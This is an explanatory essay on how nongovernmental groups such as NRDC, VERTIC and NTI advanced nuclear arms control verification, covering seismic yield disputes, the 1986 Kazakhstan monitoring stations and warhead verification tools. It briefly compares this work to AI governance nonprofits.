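# How nongovernmental organizations organized nuclear verification research, and what AI governance nonprofits share with them

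## What verification research is, and why groups outside government took it up

Nuclear verification means judging whether a state is keeping an agreement that limits its nuclear weapons or nuclear tests. Verification research develops the instruments, inspection procedures and ways of declaring an arsenal that this requires, and the expertise to use them. Governments negotiate the agreements and carry out most of the inspections. Since the 1980s, however, organizations outside government have also funded, organized or taken part in this research, often in years when no treaty was under negotiation. They include the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) in the United States, the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington. Like these groups, nonprofits that work on artificial intelligence (AI) are preparing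 verification methods for treaties that do not yet exist. Since 2023, they have drafted research agendas for checking possible international agreements on AI.

### Verification and monitoring

*Arms Control Verification*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), introduces the subject with everyday examples, such as people counting their change and conductors checking tickets on most trains. The more people trust each other, the less they need to check. Nuclear-armed rivals usually have little trust in each other, and specialists divide the checking between them into two activities.

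Monitoring is the collection of data about what a party does, such as recording tremors with a seismometer or counting bombers on an airfield. Verification is the subsequent judgment of whether the party is keeping its agreement, based on declarations and inspections as well as instruments. Governments make that judgment at the political level, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains. In the United States, when a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence community writes a separate one on monitoring if the Senate asks for it, according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2009).

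Even with good data, countries can disagree about whether one of them has violated a treaty. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed radars of this type only on the edge of a country and facing outward. The Soviet Union replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, question the radar's military significance and describe the US decision to press the matter as political. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. No outside body ruled on the case. Under the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, each side judges the other's compliance for itself, and the two take their disputes to a joint commission.

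The standard for a verification system in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook that UNIDIR produced with VERTIC, is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act, not certainty. Private groups can contribute a good deal to detection, since a well-placed instrument gives the same reading whoever owns it, but states still judge compliance.

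### The treaty cycle

Government demand for verification research follows the treaty cycle, which is the sequence of negotiation, entry into force, implementation and expiry. Negotiators want to know what they will be able to check. After a treaty enters into force, agencies need inspectors, equipment and staff to handle data. Most of those needs end when a treaty expires without a successor.

New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their deployed long-range nuclear forces, shows how much work verification takes when inspections are under way. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovating Verification* (2014), the two sides exchanged detailed data every six months, and inspectors made eighteen visits a year to missile, submarine and air bases. The inspections later stopped, though the Quincy Institute reports that both sides kept observing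 the numerical limits. Demand for verification can therefore drop even before a treaty ends. New START expired on February 5, 2026. Knox's *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) identifies it as the last in a line of strategic agreements that began in 1972.

Developing verification methods does not fit this rhythm. In 1976 an international Group of Scientific Experts began work on how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The group continued, with government support, for more than twenty years, and states concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1996. In *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that the field plan 10 to 20 years or more ahead. They also warned that large swings in funding drive away talent, raise overall costs and leave technologies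 unready when negotiators need them.

There is good evidence that American officials neglected the subject. Congress asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the country's warheads, for a plan on monitoring and verification. The agency sent two classified pages, and after a further request it sent four. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that both documents lacked the required detail. In 2014 the chairs of a Defense Science Board task force wrote that closing the gaps would take a commitment "we don't normally do well without a crisis", as *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported.

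Governments still funded verification research between treaties. The NNSA's main research office had more than $500 million in fiscal year 2020 for monitoring, detection and verification, far beyond the means of any private group. But most of that work served unilateral monitoring, in which the United States watches other countries without their cooperation. In their final report, published in 2023, the National Academies called the agency's work on arms control tools "modest", but credited the agency with a new stewardship program and test beds that help preserve skills.

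Britain fits the cycle least well. Its government expanded its verification research over some twenty years. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), attributes this partly to diplomacy, because Britain felt a need to lead on disarmament while it had less and less room to cut its own arsenal. A government can thus want verification research for its reputation, even when it expects no treaty. Outside groups later found partners among governments with such motives.

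### Why warheads are harder to verify than missiles

Most past agreements counted missiles, bombers and launchers. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle, and satellites can find many of these. A warhead is much smaller, and a state can keep it in an ordinary-looking bunker. NTI observed in 2014 that no mechanism existed for tracking individual warheads.

Secrecy is a greater difficulty than size, because states treat the design of their warheads as one of their deepest secrets and almost any close measurement would reveal some of it. Heireng and Enger (2010) explain in *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that each isotope gives off gamma rays with a characteristic pattern of energies, which surrounding materials alter. An observer with the full spectrum could estimate the composition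 of the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes the explosion possible) and learn something about its mass and shape. Even specks of contamination from a dismantlement room can reveal the isotopic composition. Chemical weapons inspectors face less of this obstacle, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states share the composition of the banned substances for peaceful purposes.

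The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) adds a legal restriction. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire such weapons (text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). Article VI commits every party, nuclear-armed or not, to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

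Under the two articles, non-nuclear-weapon states have a legitimate interest in seeing that warheads are really eliminated, but their inspectors must not learn how a warhead works. These states can raise disarmament at the review conferences that the parties hold about every five years. Inspections between two nuclear-weapon states avoid part of the problem, although the host still has its own military secrets to protect. Heireng and Enger regard the NPT's restriction as fixed, but suggest that nuclear-weapon states could reconsider some of their national secrecy rules, since civilian experts elsewhere already know much of the physics.

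### Checking a container that is said to hold a warhead

Suppose a state brings a closed container into a dismantlement hall and tells foreign inspectors it holds a warhead. The inspectors may not open it, and the host gives them no drawings or exact weight. They need to be confident that the object is a weapon, that nobody swaps it for another during the process, and that removing it meaningfully reduces the arsenal. Researchers have worked on four tools for this.

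Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors into a sensitive site while the host hides anything they are not allowed to see. UNIDIR's handbook mentions shrouds over equipment, computers switched off during the visit, and limits on which areas inspectors may enter. Here, the inspectors could walk around the container under escort while screens hid the tools for taking the weapon apart.

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no result. A detector records gamma rays from the container holding the object, and electronics inside the closed device analyze them. A green light comes on if the expected fissile material is present, and a red light if it is not. Both sides have to trust the device, because the host fears that it will leak data and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green.

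Chain of custody means the seals, tags and records that show nobody has swapped or altered an item between inspections. The inspectors would put a numbered seal on the container after the measurement and check it at each later stage. If the seal were broken, they could no longer confirm that they were following the same object, though this would not prove cheating.

A baseline declaration is a state's first statement of the warheads and nuclear materials it holds. Inspectors check later reductions against it. NTI's experts proposed that the declaration could start with just three totals, for warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. If a state declared 300 warheads and then dismantled one, 299 should remain. Without the declaration, inspectors would learn that one warhead had been dismantled but not how many were left.

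Even with all four, inspectors may be unable to prove that the object was ever a working weapon. Heireng and Enger call this the initialisation problem and suggest that inspectors instead check whether the container holds enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. If it does, and that material goes into monitored storage or the state destroys it, the state can build one fewer weapon, whatever shape the material had. This makes the inspectors' task easier, but they can claim less about what they have seen.

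Some newer work concentrates on the declaration. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that a state hand over a cryptographic commitment for each warhead, a sealed digital envelope that hides a record and prevents the state from changing it later. A "Warhead Passport" would link the commitments over a weapon's life, and the other side could occasionally challenge some of them. The scheme would reveal whether a state had changed its records, but it could not show that a record was true when the state made the commitment, so inspectors would still need something like the measurement in the hall to confirm the warheads. In 2023 the National Academies judged that warhead confirmation techniques, especially those with trusted information barriers, were "not yet mature".

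### Who the outside organizations were

Periods of low government demand left work for outside groups, and secrecy gave them another reason to do it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) complained in *Verification* (1985) that no subject in arms control suffered more from secrecy and "technical mystification". Enthusiasts claimed that satellites could read license plates from 200 kilometers up, and alarmists imagined evasion schemes that no monitoring system could defeat. Independent researchers could test such claims in public. UNIDIR's handbook adds that nongovernmental groups face fewer diplomatic and bureaucratic constraints and can publish immediately, but that they rely almost entirely on open sources, which may be wrong or incomplete.

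The organizations were funded in different ways, which affected what they could decide for themselves. VERTIC is a grant-funded charity. It describes itself in Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) as an independent, not-for-profit body that advises governments and others. It tends to work on projects that a funder has agreed to support. The Norwegian foreign ministry, for example, supported a study of multilateral disarmament verification from 2011 to 2015, for which VERTIC held six meetings of experts in South Africa, Britain, Sweden and Germany.

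NTI is also a nonprofit, but it runs its own projects with donors' money. It can choose a question, hire staff and then look for governments willing to join. NRDC is an advocacy group with scientists on its staff, best known for environmental work. Arguing openly for policies brings it an audience but also gives officials a reason to doubt its neutrality.

Policy institutes mainly produce analysis and often have mixed funding. *Reimagining Arms Control*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Acton, Vaddi and colleagues, thanks six governments and three foundations. UNIDIR publishes similar research and also relies on voluntary contributions, but it is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, not a nongovernmental organization.

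Government and outside groups were therefore not fully separate. An official at the US State Department had the idea for the UNIDIR handbook and the US government paid for it, while VERTIC commissioned the first drafts from a visiting fellow at Oxford. Researchers in this field seldom worked without government money, but they were independent in that they could publish under their own names and no government had to answer for what they wrote.

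### The five jobs

Between them, these organizations did five jobs: funding studies, convening, demonstrating, observing, and preserving expertise. A donor with money can fund a study without anyone's permission, but convening also requires standing, because officials from several countries must be willing to meet. NTI had enough standing to join the US State Department in launching a partnership of governments in 2014.

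Demonstrating a method means showing that it works where a treaty would need it, and for that a private group needs a government to grant access. NRDC obtained access in 1986, when it arranged for American scientists to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site. An independent observer watches an exercise between governments and reports on it without taking part, as VERTIC did when Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection of a dismantled warhead. Outsiders can also examine a government's program on paper. In *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a group from British Pugwash, part of an international network of scientists, reviewed the British defence ministry's research.

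Preserving expertise is the least visible of the five, and it depends on steady salaries. When a government program shrinks, its specialists retire or move to other work, and much of what they know about seals, detectors and difficult hosts was never written down. Groups outside government gave some of them a place to continue. NTI's working group on warhead declarations included David Keir of VERTIC, who had come from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and its chair, James Fuller, had worked at a US national laboratory. How well such arrangements worked is disputed. The Atlantic Council (2026) argues that much of the arms control community's practical knowledge, including knowledge of verification, has been lost, and it partly blames the community for tying its proposals to the larger cause of disarmament.

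## 1986–1991: private scientists monitor Soviet and American test sites

In the summer of 1986, American seismologists working for NRDC set up instruments in eastern Kazakhstan, near the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site. The Los Angeles Times, in *The World* (1986), described this as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. The seismologists had no treaty to verify, and the Reagan administration opposed the test ban that NRDC wanted. Their project grew out of a long dispute over whether countries could verify limits on nuclear tests. Much of that dispute was about the rock beneath the two main test sites.

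### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1976 companion treaty covered explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation. The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, but both countries said in the meantime that they were complying.

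Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification*, a history of the dispute, that the choice of a 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

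President Carter set both treaties aside to seek a complete ban on testing, and those talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban. It said the existing treaties needed better verification before anyone discussed new ones, and it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The executive branch repeated the charge for most of the decade.

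### How seismologists estimate a yield

Seismic monitoring consists of detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, but estimating the yield was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period.

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Each station measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P wave, divides it by the period of the wave, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, m. Seismologists then convert the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, with the relation

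m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

They obtain the constants a and b from past explosions of known yield. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third when b is near 0.8.

The constants also depend on the rock. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the mantle beneath Kazakhstan absorbs far less. An explosion at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site, therefore looks larger to distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. Seismologists have published these relations for the two sites:

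Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y)

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

Suppose stations around the world record a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1. The Nevada relation gives log₁₀(Y) = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons, which is more than three times the treaty limit. The Semipalatinsk relation gives log₁₀(Y) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, or about 160 kilotons, which is so close to the limit that the difference could be measurement error.

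### How a small correction produced large violations

The Semipalatinsk relation in this form dates from 1992, after the dispute had ended. In the 1970s and 1980s American analysts started from the Nevada relation and subtracted a correction, which they called the bias, for the difference between the sites. They had known since the 1960s that they needed a correction. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

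The government did not adopt a correction for Soviet tests until 1977, when it chose 0.2 magnitude units. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, wrote that the evidence at the time already pointed to at least 0.40, and they put the right value for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. Van der Vink and Paine explain the low figure as deliberate caution, since the Air Force's scientific panel wanted never to underestimate a Soviet test. That caution raised the risk of false accusations. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude of 6.1 gives about 280 kilotons on the Nevada relation, which is nearly twice the limit and still an apparent violation, while subtracting 0.4 gives about 160 kilotons.

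Critics of the treaty distrusted any correction. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and that tests of around 300 kilotons had become legal on paper. An independent measurement provides evidence against this reading. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and lose little energy to the hot mantle. Evernden and Marsh compared yields estimated from P waves and from these surface waves for 33 Soviet explosions. Without any correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times as large. With a correction of 0.45, the two methods agreed well for Semipalatinsk.

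Evernden and Marsh's analysis still put several of the largest Soviet explosions after 1978 above the limit, at 155 to 195 kilotons. They thought that slight errors in the curves or differences in the rock could account for the excess. Seismology could thus rule out the large violations that the Nevada formula had suggested, but not small ones. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests followed a pattern consistent with the limit, as Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*.

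The two sides also interpreted measurement uncertainty differently. The US government put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. A government planning to cheat could not count on the error making its test look smaller, because a 200-kiloton test might as easily be measured at 250.

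Combining independent measurements reduces the uncertainty. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n. Two methods that each have a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. Lg waves, which the Earth's crust traps and guides, provide one useful extra measurement, but they are usually too weak to use beyond a few thousand kilometers. American seismologists therefore had a practical reason to want stations inside the Soviet Union.

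The Reagan administration preferred a different instrument, CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten meters from the nuclear device and lowers an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. Officials expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock, but a one-meter error in the distance could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. CORRTEX also requires the testing country to announce the explosion and let the other side prepare, so it cannot detect secret tests, the only kind left to find under a complete ban.

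### How NRDC made the agreement

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined. Thomas Cochran, a physicist on NRDC's staff, saw an opportunity in Gorbachev's statement that verification would not prevent a ban.

On May 22, 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Cochran proposed that NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations next to each country's main test site. Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice president, obtained his government's approval, and on May 28 he signed the agreement with Adrian DeWind, the chairman of NRDC's board. Scientists could place equipment in the field and find out what went wrong without waiting for a treaty. People have since proposed that demonstrations come before negotiations for AI agreements too.

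Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in a Russian history of the Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests, report that both the Soviet defense ministry and the ministry that supplied monitoring equipment opposed agreements with the United States on this subject. But Gorbachev wanted the project to happen, even though NRDC's formal partner was a scientific academy, and it let him show Americans that he was serious about arms control.

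The agreement gave NRDC about a month to begin. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks from foundations, individuals and the public, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million. The project was the largest NRDC had undertaken up to then. The Soviet side drilled the boreholes and provided buildings, power lines and housing.

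NRDC had no seismologists. Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado took charge of the research and persuaded colleagues at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego to equip and send a team at very short notice. Scripps lent most of the first instruments and later began buying more than $600,000 worth of new ones. The U.S. government granted the export license for the equipment in little more than a week.

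The team reached Moscow on July 4 and set up the first station at Karkaralinsk on July 9, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987). By the end of August two more stations were working, at Bayanaul and Karasu. The three formed a triangle around the test site, each about 200 kilometers from it by Cochran's account. The first instruments were at the surface, but in early 1987 the teams began installing better ones in boreholes 70 to 100 meters deep, where there is less background noise.

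Other scientists wanted to join the project. In October 1986, NRDC and the Academy agreed to encourage a group of British seismologists to take part. NRDC also told US officials that it was willing to hand the project over to their government. VERTIC began work in London in 1986.

### What the two governments refused

The Soviet government would not let the Americans record its nuclear tests. The original agreement left the question open, and in July 1986 Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he expected the government to keep the instruments running. When Soviet testing resumed on February 26, 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before a test to shut down and seal the instruments. An official had to return before the station could restart, which was allowed the day after the test. Transport was difficult, and in the first weeks the stations were out of operation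 about half the time.

The Soviet Union did not normally announce its tests, but the orders to switch off gave NRDC formal advance notice of them.

The stations could still help settle the argument over yields. A P wave traveling from Nevada to Kazakhstan loses as much energy as one traveling the other way along the same path. The Kazakh stations recorded American tests, whose yields the US government knew, so scientists could measure the loss and use it to correct estimates of Soviet yields. Data from the region also had other scientific value, and the US National Science Foundation funded research on it. According to the grant record on Grantome, earlier recordings outside the Soviet literature had come from stations to the south, in Iran, Afghanistan and India.

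On the American side, NRDC had planned to put the Nevada stations on land that the government did not own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, so it did not have to ask for access to the test site. But the Soviet scientists still needed visas. In September 1986 NRDC invited five of them to help choose locations. The administration delayed a decision until after their planned departure date, then told them they could visit the proposed locations only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site and watched a CORRTEX demonstration.

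Moscow refused because it considered CORRTEX irrelevant to a complete ban and did not want to reopen a signed treaty. The scientists received visas for seven days in November and went to La Jolla, California, where they picked the three locations from slides, rock samples and geological maps. When NRDC invited three Soviet seismologists for a two-month stay in early 1987, the administration set the same conditions. Velikhov offered to send the Academy's own CORRTEX experts to a technical meeting instead, but the restrictions stayed in place.

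In February 1987 a team from the University of Nevada installed temporary instruments at the three locations. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, the full network began operating at Nelson, Deep Springs and Troy Canyon in early 1988, and a Soviet team installed its own equipment at Deep Springs. The American half of the exchange came about more than a year after the Soviet half.

### Three explosions in September 1987

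A second agreement, in June 1987, provided for a controlled experiment. In the first week of September, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions near the test site, as Cochran recounted in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1989). Two charges weighed 10 tons and one weighed 20.

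The experiment addressed decoupling, in which a country hides a test by exploding the device inside a large underground cavity, where the air absorbs some of the shock before it reaches the rock. Theorists had predicted that decoupling could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 200. A 1966 American trial in a Mississippi salt dome weakened it by a factor of about 60 at low frequencies and less at high ones. Archambeau and others therefore argued that sensitive high-frequency instruments could still detect a decoupled explosion at long range.

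The three chemical charges imitated the signal of a decoupled one-kiloton nuclear test. All three stations recorded strong signals, including at high frequencies, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). Archambeau concluded that instruments could detect such a test from well beyond 1,000 kilometers, but he was extrapolating from stations that were much closer.

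The scientists also happened to record an earthquake shortly before one of the explosions. When the recorder began to move, many of those present assumed that the charge had gone off early, but a seismologist from San Diego recognized the waves of a distant earthquake south of New Zealand. The explosion followed on schedule. Its signal had much more high-frequency energy, so the scientists could easily tell the two apart on the recording. Opponents of a test ban had long warned that a country might hide a small test behind an earthquake.

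The same month, three members of Congress and a *New York Times* reporter visited the stations. With some help from NRDC, the group also got permission to see the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. They agreed with the Pentagon that the radar would violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if it went into operation, but doubted that it could direct a missile defense. Some called the building "shoddy", which annoyed the Soviet scientists who had supported the visit. Private access of this kind depended on the hosts' goodwill, which visitors could lose by speaking freely.

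### A government takes over the network

The June 1987 agreement also called for five stations more than 1,000 kilometers from the Soviet test site, a distance at which Moscow would let them record its nuclear tests. The aim was to find out whether widely spaced stations could verify a limit as low as one kiloton.

Members of Congress proposed in July 1987 that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, although its own witnesses had complained that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory. In April 1988 the Geological Survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, nevertheless began a joint program with Soviet seismologists. Congress paid for it by adding money to a Pentagon research budget. Scripps remained the main contractor, now funded by the government instead of NRDC.

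Four of the five new stations were operating by September 1988. By then the two governments were holding a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. CORRTEX measured the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. US officials insisted the test was legal, and it probably was, since errors of this size are normal for either method. Sykes and Ekstrom calculated from seismic waves that the Soviet test on September 14 had a yield of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements (*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*).

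The verification protocol of 1990 allowed both seismic monitoring and CORRTEX measurements. It designated three Soviet seismic stations for American use, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. Arti and Obninsk were among the stations that NRDC and the Academy had agreed to set up. Cochran told the Senate that running the whole seismic network for a year cost a fraction of what a single CORRTEX measurement cost in the Soviet Union.

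### From tests to warheads

In 1989 Cochran and Velikhov led a second project, the Black Sea Experiment. NRDC organized it with the Soviet Academy and the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, a leading Soviet nuclear research center. On a Soviet cruiser near Yalta, the participants tested whether several kinds of radiation detector could reveal nuclear warheads on a ship.

According to Columbia University, the experiment examined whether passive detectors, which record the radiation an object gives off by itself without sending a beam through it, could verify limits on nuclear weapons on surface ships. If the method worked, inspectors could check a ship without opening a missile. But gamma-ray readings could also expose design secrets, a risk that the seismic stations had not posed. The Soviet government let a private American group near a far more sensitive object than the seismic work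 had involved.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by researchers from the wartime bomb program, worked on warheads mainly through joint studies. In 1987 it began a five-year project with scientists from the Soviet Academy on verifying deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. They studied how to check that a country had stopped producing fissile material and had destroyed warheads, and they worked out procedures for monitoring dismantlement without intrusive access. Cochran and Paine (1992) told a Senate committee that almost all US–Soviet discussion of these questions over the previous decade had been unofficial, because the US government was hostile to such controls.

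The project ended in a series of higher-level meetings between October and December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Americans from NRDC, the Federation, universities and national laboratories met with officials of the Soviet and Russian foreign ministries, the scientific directors of the two Soviet weapons laboratories, and senior Ukrainian officials. The talks were unofficial only in form, since many of these officials and directors held the positions that a real agreement would require.

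The US Energy Department had tried to keep its laboratory experts away from the joint workshops, arguing that the topics were not on the administration's arms control agenda. In mid-December, when the Soviet government collapsed, the department let two weapons scientists join the delegation to Ukraine.

The Americans went to the December meetings in Moscow and Kyiv to learn each party's position on eliminating warheads, and they did. They also hoped that Russia and Ukraine would start keeping a verified inventory of the warheads leaving Ukraine, with the United States joining later. Officials of the former Soviet defense ministry refused unless the United States took part from the beginning. Reformers in the Russian foreign ministry said that they personally had no objection, but feared that conservatives would accuse them of selling out Russian security. NRDC could bring the right officials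 together, but it had no commitment from the U.S. government to offer them.

Cochran and Paine then took the ideas to Congress. They proposed that the two countries exchange totals for each type of warhead and for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, in effect a baseline declaration. The countries would then provide lists of serial numbers and locations, updated every six months. Each warhead awaiting dismantlement would receive a tag based on its own physical characteristics. They also asked for about $20 million a year in public money to employ up to 7,000 former Soviet weapons experts on civilian work, in a program that NRDC would administer on the American side.

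### How much the projects moved governments

Amramina and Pilipenko claim that the seismic project broke a deadlock in the test ban negotiations and showed that scientists and private organizations can achieve what politicians cannot. The timing offers some support for this. On August 8, 1986, a few weeks after the first station opened, the House of Representatives passed a binding moratorium for the first time, voting to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC, which had briefed members and their staff, credited its project with changing moderates' view of Soviet attitudes. But House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision that autumn.

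In September 1987, two weeks after the chemical explosions, the two governments announced negotiations with the ultimate goal of ending all nuclear tests. Physics Today said only that the project "may have helped" bring about the negotiations. That caution is reasonable, because both sides had their own motives. Gorbachev had sought a ban since 1985, and the American side got the talks it had wanted from the start, on verifying the old treaties before any discussion of lower limits.

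Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that verification was technically adequate throughout, and that the obstacle was that successive US administrations wanted to continue testing. They point out that in 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk and withdrew the offer after Moscow accepted it. The institutions that judged whether a ban was verifiable also opposed it. Van der Vink and Paine cite Frank Gaffney, a senior Pentagon official until 1987, who described the thinking of officials hoping to slow progress toward a ban. The more time negotiators spent on monitoring methods that a ban would not need, he wrote, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one.

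The history of the cheating charge fits this account better than the claim of a breakthrough. In June 1988, a month after the Office of Technology Assessment published its findings, the head of the arms control agency repeated to Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Asked why, he pointed to the lack of reliable verification. The U.S. government did not soften this wording until February 1990, under a new president. It also refused to release the yields of five past Soviet tests and the joint test of 1988, though the Soviet government had no objection. NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the data, and the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

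Two underground tests at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material in February 1989, and a popular movement formed to close the site. The last test there took place that October. Seismology had little to do with why testing stopped. Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing by law in 1992.

These accounts all come from interested parties. Paine worked for NRDC, and van der Vink for the IRIS consortium, which had a part in the government-funded network. Amramina and Pilipenko were both affiliated with the Institute of Physics of the Earth, NRDC's working partner in Moscow. Amramina and Pilipenko's most useful evidence therefore weakens their own case. Seismologists who took part told them that specialists on both sides had already known most of the results, including the difference between the rock in Nevada and in Kazakhstan.

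The project's influence came more from access than from new science. Until the summer of 1986, an American official could say that Moscow would never accept foreign instruments near its test site. Once the instruments were installed there, it was easier for Congress to pay for a permanent network and for negotiators to name stations in a protocol. The project did not persuade the Reagan administration to want a test ban.

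## 1986–2010: VERTIC and NTI are founded and find their roles

In 1986, NRDC could put seismometers in Kazakhstan only because the Soviet government let it. VERTIC, founded in London that year, had no access to test sites, so it worked with data anyone could obtain. NTI began in Washington in 2001 with a $250 million pledge from one donor. It first became known for helping to secure nuclear material and turned to verification late in the decade.

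### A London group working from public data

Jeremy Leggett, a geologist at Imperial College, set up VERTIC because he thought the armed forces of the nuclear powers were misusing his science. He knew that seismologists could detect underground tests. But according to *Waiting for the earth to move*, Wilkie's newspaper profile of the group, the military controlled the research, its interpretation and how it reached governments. Leggett wanted to end that control. The American dispute over Soviet yields suggests his concern had some basis.

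The group was first called the Verification Technology Information Centre. Its first employee was Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist who had lectured in Auckland and Canberra, where she encountered the arms control movement through Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. She became director in 1989, when Leggett left to become Greenpeace's first director of science.

VERTIC's best-known early success was predicting a Chinese nuclear test. It announced that a test was imminent two weeks before China exploded a nuclear device underground at Lop Nor, its test site in Xinjiang, on October 5, 1993. Vipin Gupta, a doctoral student at Imperial College, had spent three years studying the site in commercial satellite images. The images were too coarse to show trucks or even large buildings, but he used software to draw more detail out of them, mapped the site, and learned to recognize preparations for a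 test.

Philip McNab, who worked for VERTIC, kept a computer in the bedroom of his north London flat. Every half hour it received a bulletin from the US earthquake service, which collected readings from 71 seismographs. The computer sounded a siren if an event came from Lop Nor, and that morning the siren woke him. VERTIC announced the test about three hours after the explosion and gave a range for its yield, as Andreas Persbo, a later director, recounted in VERTIC's *Science* (2019). China at first declined to confirm the test and referred to natural earthquakes in the region. Roger Clark, a geophysicist at the University of Leeds, then examined recordings from six English towns and found the pattern of an explosion.

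Wilkie reported a magnitude of 5.5 and a yield of 20 to 40 kilotons. For that magnitude, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of about 25 kilotons and the Nevada formula gives about 90. Neither formula was made for Lop Nor, so the yield remained an estimate.

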